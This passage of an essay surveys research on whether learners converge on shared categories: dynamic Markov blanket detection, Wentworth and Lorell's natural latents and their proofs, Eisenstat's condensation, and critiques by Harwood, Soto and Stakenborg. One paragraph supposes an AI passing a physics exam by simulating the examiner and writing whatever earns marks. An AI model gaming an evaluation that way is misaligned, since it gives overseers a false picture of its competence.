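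Stoica's argument seems stronger, at least for the purpose of finding objects. For any split, there is some list that singles it out, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the split into familiar things. On the optimistic side, *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) argues that, under certain constraints, even the order of cause and effect can emerge this way.

However, this argument does not show that strawberries are a human invention. If it makes the division into parts a matter of choice, it does so for gold atoms as much as for fruit. A human-blind model would also learn from instruments such as microscopes and thermometers, which record what happened at a place and a time, rather than from a bare Hamiltonian and state, which no instrument supplies. Such a model already has space, and often particles, and has to work out how to group them.

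### Objects with moving boundaries

One way to group particles is to look for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of boundary variables *b* that, once known, make the inside *z* of a system statistically independent of the outside *s*:

p(*s*, *z* | *b*) = p(*s* | *b*) p(*z* | *b*).

If we knew everything that had happened at the skin of a strawberry, including every flow of heat and moisture, we could learn nothing more about the weather by studying the pulp. Judea Pearl introduced this kind of boundary, called a Markov blanket, as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others then used it to define what a thing is, in a theory called the free energy principle.

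The definition of an object as anything with a Markov blanket is far too broad, because any arbitrary stretch of a fuse has one, and so does a single particle at a single instant. Friston's followers often also required that the boundary always consist of the same material. This excludes flames, waves and living things, which all exchange matter with their surroundings, but still includes the arbitrary stretch of fuse.

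Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, let the boundary move and use simplicity to choose among the enormous number of boundaries this allows. Their algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the position of each particle, but no information about which elements belong together. It labels each element as object, boundary or environment. (If it is looking for several objects, each has its own object and boundary labels.) An element's label can change from one moment to the next, but it can't go from object to environment without being boundary in between.

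Each label also has a small set of summary variables, and the algorithm tries to account for an element's measurements using only the variables for its current label. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the summaries change by a linear rule,

(*s*, *b*, *z*) at the next step = *A*(*s*, *b*, *z*) + a constant + noise,

where the matrix *A* has zeros wherever the object would affect the environment directly, or the reverse. All influence has to pass through the boundary.

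The algorithm fits the model by using its current summaries to estimate the labels, then using those labels to improve the summaries. After several rounds, it updates the rules. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises unnecessary complexity, so a labelling scores well if it makes the whole system, including the environment, simple to describe. Beck and Ramstead ran the procedure at least ten times on each problem and reported the run with the best score.

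They also define two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time in a given environment, whatever is inside them. This definition is too loose for the strawberry task, because a fake with the right surface behaviour would count as a strawberry even if it had no cells.

### Four experiments

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. The simplest was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one side knocks a ball out on the other. Each run started with zero to three balls away from the rest. An older method with fixed boundaries picked out one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm found two ways to divide the balls into object, boundary and environment. In the more common one, the object is the balls swinging on either side, and the environment is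 the balls that hang nearly still. The boundary is the balls in the instant of collision, so most of the time it is empty. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment.

Beck and Ramstead say that both partitions match ways people see the toy, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. That is fair, but neither partition treats a ball as an object. In the first, the "object" leaves one ball and reappears in another at the far end, so it is more like a swinging motion than a thing that swings.

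The second system was a burning fuse, with the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply recorded at 200 points along it. The result was closer to common sense. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, the front and back edges of the burning zone as its boundary, and both burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. When one flame went out, the object label disappeared. This answers critics who had said that Markov blankets couldn't handle flames. Oddly, the summary variable for the environment tracked the flame's position, while the flame's own variable tracked the heat it released. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse.

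The third test, the Lorenz attractor, is a single point that moves chaotically around two loops and switches between them at irregular times, so it has no parts to separate. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near the left loop, "environment" near the right one and "boundary" as it crossed between them. These labels distinguished two ways of behaving, and Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as one object that changes its identity.

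The last experiment, which is the most relevant to cells, used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on distance. In Beck and Ramstead's version, a disordered mix of particles gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, the whip-like tails of some microbes, and the nucleus tightens. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the initial disordered state, the simple membrane, the complex membrane, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus.

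The algorithm labelled parts of the "cell" and stages in its development, but gave no label to the cell as a whole. It gave the membrane a new label when it grew its flagella, although a biologist would say that the same membrane had changed shape. A few particles that circulated between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. Beck and Ramstead had hoped to separate the parts and had set up the model to favour small, localised objects, so this was not a failure by their standards. But it is not evidence that a search for simple dynamics would find whole cells. The test also used simulated particles designed to look lifelike, so it does not show how the method would handle measurements of real tissue.

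### Boundaries in the model and in the world

In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues object to defining things by their Markov blankets. They distinguish Pearl's use of a blanket as a feature of a statistical model from Friston's use of it as a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The mathematics supports only Pearl's use. A model's blankets depend on the modeller's choice of variables and connections, so finding a blanket in a model does not by itself show that there is a boundary in the world.

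Beck and Ramstead's algorithm answers part of this objection, because nobody draws the boundary in advance. But people still decided what to measure at each point of the fuse, how many objects to allow, and how many summary variables each object could have. The score can compare partitions only within those limits. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the fitted models also forecast poorly. The linear rule treats any more complicated behaviour as noise, and once the data stop, the labels soon become uniformly uncertain.

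Beck and Ramstead say that good labels for objects are useful for prediction, generalisation and compressing data. For example, a proton contains many smaller particles, but someone who knows that it is a proton can predict how it will interact with other things while ignoring what goes on inside. They deny that labelled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance" and do not claim to have found the one correct list of objects in nature.

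By Dennett's test, labels that compress the data pick out real patterns. If a search for short descriptions kept returning the same objects however people set it up, that would be good evidence that the objects were not just products of the set-up. But two searches on the same five balls in Newton's cradle can return different objects, even when both describe the physics correctly.

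## When two learners must share a category

Accurate prediction alone does not determine which categories a learner will use. Quine made the same point about science, arguing that two theories can agree about every possible observation and still have entirely different internal structures. Yet people's categories match far better than this would suggest. Toddlers learn new words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do if every grouping of things were an equally likely meaning. But toddlers have the same kinds of brains and eyes as the people who teach them, so their success is weak evidence about which categories a human-blind model would use. To draw conclusions about such a model, we need an argument based on how the world is arranged.

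### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis as the start of such an argument. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divided it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the categories of everyday human thought and language.
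3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, consists of an enormous number of atoms, but you can predict the rest of the gearbox from the gear's angle alone. Wentworth's main explanation for such summaries is chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any slight uncertainty about their positions grows until an observer has no idea where each ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box don't change, so only they are worth remembering. His "telephone theorem" generalises this. When information passes along a chain in which each link affects only the next, information survives indefinitely only in quantities that every link passes on exactly.

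Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. The world might have short summaries that every mind learns, but "strawberry" might not be one of them. A human-blind model would then share our concepts of temperature and pressure but not our concept of fruit. The claims are also about information that matters at a distance from an object. A gear's angle is enough for somebody modelling the gearbox but not for somebody modelling how the metal wears, and the strawberry task requires detail that hardly affects anything outside the fruit.

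Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical. He planned to test them by simulating realistic systems in detail and checking whether only a small amount of information reaches distant places and whether people would recognise it. He thought the third claim mainly needed theorems, but in 2021 he wasn't sure which theorems to prove.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a relevant theorem in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to know when Bob's latent must contain the information in hers, whichever latent he uses.

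The answer depends on two conditions, which we can illustrate with the earlier two bags, one of fair coins and one of coins that land heads nine times in ten. Suppose somebody picks a bag at random, then throws 100 of its coins in one room and 100 in another. If you know which bag it was, the throws in one room tell you nothing more about the throws in the other. The bag therefore mediates between the rooms. In general, a latent *M* is a mediator if

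P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *M*) = P(*X*₁ | *M*) P(*X*₂ | *M*).

A Markov blanket creates the same kind of independence.

The throws in either room are also enough to identify the bag, which makes the bag redundant. A latent *L* is redundant if

H(*L* | *X*₁) = 0 and H(*L* | *X*₂) = 0,

where H(*L* | *X*₁) is the average amount of information about *L* that somebody who knows *X*₁ is still missing. With 100 throws in each room, the missing amount is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. With only one throw in each room, the bag would still be a mediator, but it would not be redundant, because a single throw leaves about 0.85 of the original 1 bit missing. Slater's clique of friends, any few of whom indicate the rest, has a similar property, and so do the many copies of a pointer state in quantum Darwinism.

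A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Suppose we divide the gas into small chunks that each still contain a great many molecules. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one chunk, so it is redundant. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk by studying a distant chunk, because chaos has destroyed any other connection between them. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and a learner that had never felt heat or seen a thermometer would have the same reasons to use it.

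### Why a rival model must contain it

The central theorem is that if *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and you can work out *L* from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, then you can also work out *L* from *M*.

When the conditions hold exactly, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent for any fixed value of *M*, so anything you calculate from *X*₁ alone is independent of anything you calculate from *X*₂ alone. You can calculate *L* from either one, so *L* must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so *L* has just one possible value for each value of *M*.

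The theorem also tolerates errors. Let ε_med be the number of bits by which *M* falls short of making the two parts independent, and let ε_red be the most that anyone who knows only one part is missing about *L*. Then

H(*L* | *M*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most of the flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The majority result is nearly redundant because it is almost always the same in both batches. The results are likely to differ only if the bias is very close to one half. Averaged over all possible biases, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who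 knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still informative.

In this example, neither variable is quite a natural latent. The majority is not a mediator, because if one batch has 55% heads, the other probably has about 55% too, and knowing that both had mostly heads does not explain why the percentages are so close. The bias mediates, but no finite batch determines it exactly. If we round the bias too finely, the two batches will often give different answers, and if we round it too coarsely, they will remain correlated in ways that the rounded number can't explain. The bags avoid this problem because there are only two of them, far apart. A gap between a category and its rivals therefore helps a great deal, while a category like "hurricane", which shades into weaker storms, would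 have the same rounding problem.

A natural latent is redundant, so by the theorem every mediator determines it. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's explains the whole connection between the two parts, Bob's determines hers. If both are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information and differ only in how they label it.

No other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁, the complete record of the first room, as his latent. It is trivially a mediator, because somebody who knows *X*₁ can't learn anything more about it from *X*₂. Alice's latent can be contained in that record only if *X*₁ alone determines it. Bob could also have used *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

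Bob's lazy choice also shows a weakness in the guarantee. The full record of the throws determines which bag they came from, but Bob may never have worked it out. Similarly, a human-blind model could contain enough information to recognise a strawberry without having a variable for strawberries, and extracting the category might take a very long calculation. The theorem is weaker than the convergence claim because it covers only the information a model must contain, not the summaries that minds learn and use.

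Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a learner that can pass only a little information from its observations to its predictions will tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should be useful to a learner when some of its inputs are missing or wrong. Both arguments depend on limits that a very large model might not have.

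Ziyin and Chuang prove that two deep linear networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data, end up with the same internal representation apart from a rotation. Most equally good solutions do not match in this way, so the agreement comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small, noisy steps. But the proof covers only a simple kind of network, which can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add them up, and it suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down.

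### What the theorem takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts. The error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for different predictions. This is a problem for the strawberry task, because a model that could build a strawberry would presumably predict living tissue much better than any biologist. But the two learners only have to agree about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it may be possible to find measurements coarse enough that biologists and the model predict them about equally well.

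The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Stoica's argument suggests that the bare quantum description may not supply such a division. Even a model that learns from instruments could group its measurements in many ways, and the choice affects which latents are natural. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The error bound grows with the number of parts, so treating every roll as a separate part gives a poor guarantee. The bound is probably much better if we treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

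For strawberries, the parts could be two halves of one fruit, two fruits from one field, or two fruits from different continents. Two halves of a fruit share its ripeness and recent weather, while fruits from different continents share little beyond what makes them strawberries (their genomes are the obvious candidate). The theorem applies to each of these pairs and gives no reason to prefer the one that corresponds to the English word "strawberry".

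### Latents that may not exist

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation alone reveals some fact with certainty and that fact explains everything the two have in common. Suppose instead that *X*₁ is a fair coin and *X*₂ is an unreliable copy of it, wrong one time in ten. Each carries about 0.53 bits of information about the other. A latent that ignores both coins leaves all 0.53 bits unexplained. Using the first coin as the latent explains the connection, but someone who sees only the copy is missing 0.47 bits of information about the first coin. Nothing else we could calculate from the two coins does better. Alice and Bob could describe the relation between the coins in different ways without either being mistaken.

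Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a looser definition, the "stochastic" natural latent. It replaces the requirement that either part reveal the latent with a weaker one, that once you know one part, learning the other gives you no more information about the latent. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up, and its owner gets goose pimples, below exactly the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the owner's skin, though they still don't know the temperature. Temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is colder than the threshold is a "deterministic" natural latent, because either observation would reveal it.

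Stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones, because a researcher can look for three measurements each of which mediates between the other two. But the guarantee of translation applies to deterministic latents. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good exists too. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and believed the error would grow at most ninefold.

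Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to improve that number. After about 20 hours, they found that one step of the proof was invalid, and with Lorell's help they found cases in which the error from that step grew without limit. Their report, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), describes long computer searches for a counterexample to the result itself. The worst case they found had a deterministic error about 1.82 times the stochastic one, so they still believed the result, but they could not prove it.

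Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after spending about a month getting AI models to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) shows that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, the errors of the best deterministic latent add up to at most 1,771 times those of any stochastic latent. The proof also works for a version of the conjecture that one reader had already written out independently. Other readers soon reduced the constant to 96, showed that it can't be lower than about 1.948, and proved a version for any number of observations. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, contributed a counterexample to a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

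The size of the constant matters in practice. If the errors of a stochastic latent add up to a hundredth of a bit, a constant of 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has errors of less than one bit, which is no guarantee for a yes-or-no category. With a constant near 2, the limit would be about a fiftieth of a bit. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, but the result makes the theorem much more likely to apply to messy data.

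### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It starts from a flaw in the idea that good categories are those that compress data. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains that the most compressed version of a file can be an incomprehensible mess, which you have to unpack completely before you can answer any question about the file. Eisenstat's theory measures how much you have to read to answer a given set of questions. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls the property this measure favors "local relevance", since a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

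Demski compares this to an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The system is judged only by the total amount of text fetched, and less is better.

Suppose the questions are about three strawberries from one plant. The plant is equally likely to be either of two varieties, and each fruit is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, independently of the others. A full description of one fruit takes 2 bits, and a description of all three takes 4, because they share a variety. If each fruit has its own notebook, the clerk reads 4 bits to answer a question about two fruits when 3 would do, because the variety is recorded in both notebooks. If everything is in a single notebook, the clerk reads 4 bits to answer a question about one fruit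 when 2 would do. The best arrangement has one notebook for the variety, tagged with all three fruits, and a separate notebook for each fruit's ripeness. The variety gets its own notebook only because the clerk then reads the minimum number of bits for every possible set of questions, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation.

Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close to this ideal must approximately correspond. A notebook and all the more general ones, whose tags include all of its tags and more, form a bundle. In any two perfect arrangements, corresponding bundles contain the same information. Individual notebooks don't always match, because two learners can distribute the information differently within a bundle.

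In 2026 researchers worked out how condensation relates to natural latents. You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting it in a notebook with every tag and giving each observation its own notebook for whatever is left over. The errors at most double. Conversely, a good condensation provides a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observations, which you can recover if one observation is missing but not necessarily from a single observation alone. Condensation is the more general theory because it allows categories within categories. That should suit biology, where fruits share a plant, plants share a variety, and varieties share a species.

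In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the requirement that a single observation reveal a category. In one example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from different biased dice. No single sum reveals the bias of either die, but the sums together do if each die contributes to enough of them. Eisenstat says that the latents of two good models of this kind will match one to one if they are also well separated, meaning that no two latents in a model affect nearly the same set of observations. Without that separation, he says, a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other.

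The second case may be common. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at random each moment. One learner might remember the point's position at some moments, and another its position at others. Neither has a variable that exactly matches one of the other's, but each can estimate any of the other's variables from a few of its own. A tree raises a related problem. A learner may need to see the branches to infer the overall shape, and then it is unclear how to separate the large-scale category from the smaller ones. Two learners could therefore translate everything and still not share a list of categories.

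Demski also points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. One example is two fair coin flips and whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but no two share any information. A separate notebook for each fact would store 3 bits in total when 2 would do. With notebooks only for the coins, the clerk has to read 2 bits to answer the one-bit question of whether they match. The theory also ignores how much computation a notebook requires, so one with instructions that take a million years to follow could still count as efficient.

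Eisenstat's theory also has to start from a list of variables that the learners share. Demski prefers to treat them as the questions a learner wants to answer, because even dividing raw observations into variables imposes a set of concepts. He reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is looking for agreement between minds rather than one correct way to represent the world. That aim is close to Franklin-Hall's view of natural kinds. But Demski notes that the mathematics does not yet reflect the difference from Wentworth's theory, since for given questions it can still yield a single correct set of latents, apart from their labels.

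### The 2023 critique

Most of these results came after *Natural Abstractions*, a long critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023). They separated the natural abstraction hypothesis from what they call the redundant information hypothesis, the claim that a particular piece of mathematics correctly describes the shared summaries. The first could be true even if the second is false. In that case, a human-blind model might share our categories for reasons that no theorem about redundancy captures.

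Chan and Lang also wrote out formal proofs of two of Wentworth's earlier results, including the telephone theorem. With Jenner, they then criticised the research programme's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. The mathematics has progressed a great deal. Wentworth and Lorell now have exact definitions, error bounds and a theorem about translating between models, roughly what Wentworth couldn't yet formulate in 2021. The record on methods is mixed. It took outsiders to find the error in the August 2025 proof, but a computer has checked its replacement.

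How relevant the theorems are is still largely open. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two learners with equivalent latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorems also don't help decide whether the world contains many natural latents or whether human words refer to them, the two claims Wentworth originally wanted to test on realistic simulations. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 examples are coins, dice and gases, and they argue informally for all of them except Carol's coin.

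## Whether the categories change with the observer

Gases and coins are easy cases, partly because everyone observes them in much the same way. To find out whether a category depends on the observer, we have to vary the observer, preferably one feature at a time. An observer might have different goals or senses, have more computing power, or work at a different scale. A category could survive one of these changes but not another.

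### Caring about one molecule

In 2024 Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth that pressure seems a natural summary of a gas because people care about large-scale patterns. Somebody who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

Wentworth answered that this person would still be left with pressure, temperature and volume, because the motion of the molecules is chaotic. Each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's path more than a hundredfold. Even if quantum mechanics let you locate every molecule in a one-litre jar of air to within the width of an atomic nucleus, after a handful of collisions, in less than a billionth of a second, you could no longer say which way a given molecule was heading. It would then wander at random, and within a few minutes it could be anywhere in the jar.

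Soto still objected that pressure and the molecule's position sort the microstates of the gas in independent ways. Pressure doesn't tell you whether the molecule is on the left or the right, so tracking pressure doesn't help you locate it. Wentworth replied that observers can't choose which groups to track. Their instruments determine which microstates they can tell apart, and they can choose only how much of that information to discard. Nothing an ordinary instrument records now will predict where the molecule will be much later any better than the usual summary does.

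Both of them seem right. The person who cares about the molecule has no alternative summary to use, because there is nothing to put in one, but also has no particular reason to keep track of pressure. Wentworth himself mentioned an extreme case, somebody who wants to know only the tenth digit or so of the molecule's position. No observation improves on a guess, so this odd goal removes the need for categories and doesn't create new ones.

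Soto then concluded more generally that observers with different sensors could have different good summaries, because a good summary keeps what matters from everything the observer can distinguish. Wentworth accepted this. An instrument that followed single molecules for a billionth of a second would need a much longer summary. In 2025 Wentworth nevertheless wrote that, for a gas, it makes no difference whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. This is compatible with Soto's conclusion only because Wentworth was talking about predictions after a short time has passed, when the extra precision is useless.

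### Other senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) considers two systems that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. The first may form the category "blue", but the second will not. Harwood suspects that giving a system the wrong senses could make any category disappear.

A change of senses is less likely to eliminate a category based on a cluster of properties than one based on a single property, such as "blue". A black-and-white camera cannot register that a strawberry is red, but it still records the shape, the seeds on the outside and the leaves of the plant, which go together as reliably as they do in colour. A chemical sensor would miss the shape but detect the smell. We should therefore expect the categories that support good predictions to be the ones that survive a change of senses,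 provided that the new senses detect some of the cluster.

Wentworth replies to Harwood that observers don't need similar senses if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but these became useful categories once people could build detectors. Soto had reached much the same view by the end of his own exchange. An observer that builds a thermal camera can distinguish more than before, and two observers who keep adding such instruments may lose most of the peculiarities they started with. But Soto thought that how far they would converge was a quantitative question that nobody had answered.

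*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it appears to the animal, given its senses and needs. Most observers never build instruments, such as thermal cameras, that extend their senses. A human-blind model that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't build them either. Its engineers choose its senses, and it will not discover fruit if they give it only telescope recordings.

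### More computing power

An observer with limited memory needs summaries. One with unlimited memory and speed might not, and Wentworth's standard illustration is an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which Wentworth wrote, he says that human categories would be present in such a model only in the sense that it contains simulations of humans. The AI would not use them in its reasoning. It could pass a physics exam without any concept of force, by simulating the examiner and writing down whatever marks on the paper led to a good grade. (Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and does not expect real AI to work like this.)

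One reader asked why this would matter if the AI could do everything a system with human categories could. Wentworth replied that the goal has to be stated in the AI's own terms. To ask this AI for a strawberry, its operators would have to specify one in terms of quantum fields.

No ordinary computer could be this observer. Writing down the quantum state of only 300 two-level particles takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a strawberry contains vastly more particles. A quantum computer would not need to write out the list, but it would need about as many parts as the thing it simulated, and somebody would still have to measure the fruit's initial state. The example therefore illustrates the same logical point as the program that predicts gliders without representing them, but we need not treat it as a prediction about real observers.

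A milder version of the worry is realistic. A model that could never simulate the world may still have enough memory to avoid generalising about its training data. A reader of Stakenborg's *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), an essay that criticises theories of convergence, reported an experiment in which a network learned which passages of text occur near one another. When the network could memorise the collection, it reached 97% accuracy in training, but what it had learned was useless on new material. When a network of the same design learned from a collection too large to memorise, its accuracy was only about 43%, but it sorted novels it had never seen into coherent groups. If this holds more widely, the designers of a human-blind model should want far more data than the model can store.

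### Two goals on one board

Goals are the hardest thing to vary on their own, because creatures with different goals usually also have different bodies. Honeybees have a category for the dance that indicates distant flowers, which people lacked until they had studied bees for years, but bees also have different eyes and much smaller brains. Harwood therefore invented a game in which only the goal differs.

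The board has 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white at random. A player can see the whole board, move a cursor one pixel at a time, and flip the pixel under the cursor. Player A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4 × 4 square. With unlimited memory, either player could use a list of what to do at each of the 36 positions. Harwood expects that if the players have to keep their programs short, A will form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle".

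The two players' categories carry no information about each other. The middle square covers 16 of the 36 pixels, or four ninths of the board, and it also covers four ninths of the top half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help you predict whether it is in the middle. The categories differ this much even though both players see the same board through the same senses and have the same limits on memory.

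However, the board is random. No pixel predicts any other, so the only reason to group pixels comes from the players' goals. In a strawberry field, the leaves, flowers and fruit predict one another whatever anybody wants from them. One reader of Harwood's essay pointed out that the game also has structure to discover when both players are on the board at once. They agree about 18 of the pixels and fight over the other 18, so each needs the other's categories to predict what will happen, and "top half" becomes a fact about the environment.

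Real goals also produce different categories among people, who share the same senses and brains. Traditional navigators in the Pacific keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island, off to the side of their route, and following its bearing against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island, which may not exist, to be a refuge for emergencies. Sailors and biologists likewise disagree about whether dolphins belong with fish. Dolphins have fins and a streamlined body like a tuna's, but also lungs and milk like a horse's. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, an essay on how definitions can be wrong, takes a position much like Dupré's, that a category has to capture some statistical structure in the world but that more than one category can do this.

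### A discrete set

Wentworth accepts examples like the dolphin. He claims that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and that an observer's goals and senses affect which of them it uses but not which ones are in the set. On his view, an alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth would have no category for trees, but if it had one, that category would not be slightly different from ours.

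Weak observers need only a small share of the natural abstractions in their environment, so two of them may have few in common. More capable observers need more. Wentworth argues for this with a board game whose players learn the winning condition only near the end. Until then, it makes sense for them to gather resources and information that would help with almost any condition. Similarly, an observer whose immediate goals keep changing has reason to learn many categories and to pick up new ones quickly. On this view, a fully general observer can use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, even if it isn't using most of them at any given moment.

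He accepts that other ways of thinking are possible. A system can reason correctly at a lower level without categories, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. It can also use categories that don't match the world, which takes little computation but leads to mistakes. He says that reasoning that is both correct and efficient uses natural abstractions.

An early critic doubted that the set is discrete. Suppose you have to reproduce a photograph of a dog as accurately as possible using only 100 colours. If the photograph changes slightly, the best 100 colours should change slightly too, and the critic expected concepts to behave in the same way. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that form six clumps. Different methods will put the centre of a clump in slightly different places, but they will all find six clumps, or perhaps three or two if the points are viewed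 from the side, with no gradual transition between these numbers.

That works only where there is a gap between a category and its rivals, as there is for gold but not for hurricanes. So discreteness is a property of some environments, not of good categories in general. Another reader pointed out that an observer's values don't affect its summary as long as it can keep everything relevant. But when even the shortest complete summary is too long, the observer has to choose what to leave out, and that choice depends on what it wants. This may often happen with living things, since a complete summary of what strawberry plants have in common would include most of a genome.

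### What would refute the hypothesis

Harwood complained that whenever he said in these arguments that many systems don't share categories, the other person would agree but not count this against the hypothesis. If every failure to converge is due to different senses, a different environment, too little memory or different goals, then the hypothesis is only that identical systems form identical categories. He called this the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* went further and thought the original hypothesis was too unclear to be true or false.

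Wentworth accepts that the environments have to be mostly the same, but says that observers with different goals and constraints should still converge if both have fairly general capabilities. He says that a failure to converge is one of the standard things that would prove him wrong. But the hypothesis could become empty if "general" means "able to use nearly all the natural abstractions", because then no general system could be a counterexample.

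We can avoid the circle by measuring generality another way, such as by how well a system does on tasks unlike any it trained on. Two systems that did well but had little in common inside would then count against Wentworth. We can also test discreteness on weak systems by changing a system's goal in small steps and seeing whether its categories drift or jump. In Harwood's game they would surely drift, because there are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible target patterns, and moving the border by one pixel gives a new goal and a new pair of categories. Wentworth could fairly answer that his claim does not cover a random board with such a narrow goal, but it would cover the same experiment in a simulated ecosystem.

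Harwood also describes less trivial positions. His colleague Alex Altair suggested that small changes in goals might produce small changes in categories, and that only wildly different goals would produce very different ones. Another possibility is that there is an objective set of categories that many observers never use, just as general relativity can be correct although most agents don't need it.

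Wentworth could keep his hypothesis even if a capable human-blind model had no category for strawberries, because he doesn't have to count "strawberry" as part of the set. The hypothesis is therefore harder to refute than any particular claim about fruit.

### Categories at different scales

Stakenborg challenges the hypothesis using its best example, a gas. She argues that if the categories used to describe a gas depend on the observer, other categories probably do too. Her main evidence is that the entropy of a gas depends on how physicists describe it. To count the microstates of a classical gas, they divide the possible positions and velocities into small regions, because otherwise there would be infinitely many microstates. The physics of the molecules doesn't fix the size of these regions, and a different size gives a different entropy. Entropy also rises only in a coarse-grained description,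 whereas entropy calculated from the exact probabilities of the microstates never increases.

The choice of cells matters less than this suggests. Suppose a gas expands into twice the volume. Each molecule now has twice as many cells to be in, so the entropy rises by one bit per molecule, whether the cells are large or small. Observers using cells of different sizes would calculate different totals but agree about every change they could measure. Stranger coarse-grainings, such as one that groups microstates by the position of a single molecule, would give other answers. But Wentworth's reply to Soto applies to them, because nobody could use them to predict anything for long.

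Stakenborg has two further objections about heat. First, to explain why entropy was lower in the past, physicists have to assume that the universe began in a very orderly state, which the laws of motion don't imply. Second, temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light can have the same temperature and almost nothing else in common. The first objection shows that the categories depend on history, but every observer in the universe shares that history. As for the second, the molecules and the light will exchange energy until their temperatures match, whatever they are made of, which gives an observer a good reason to put them in the same category.

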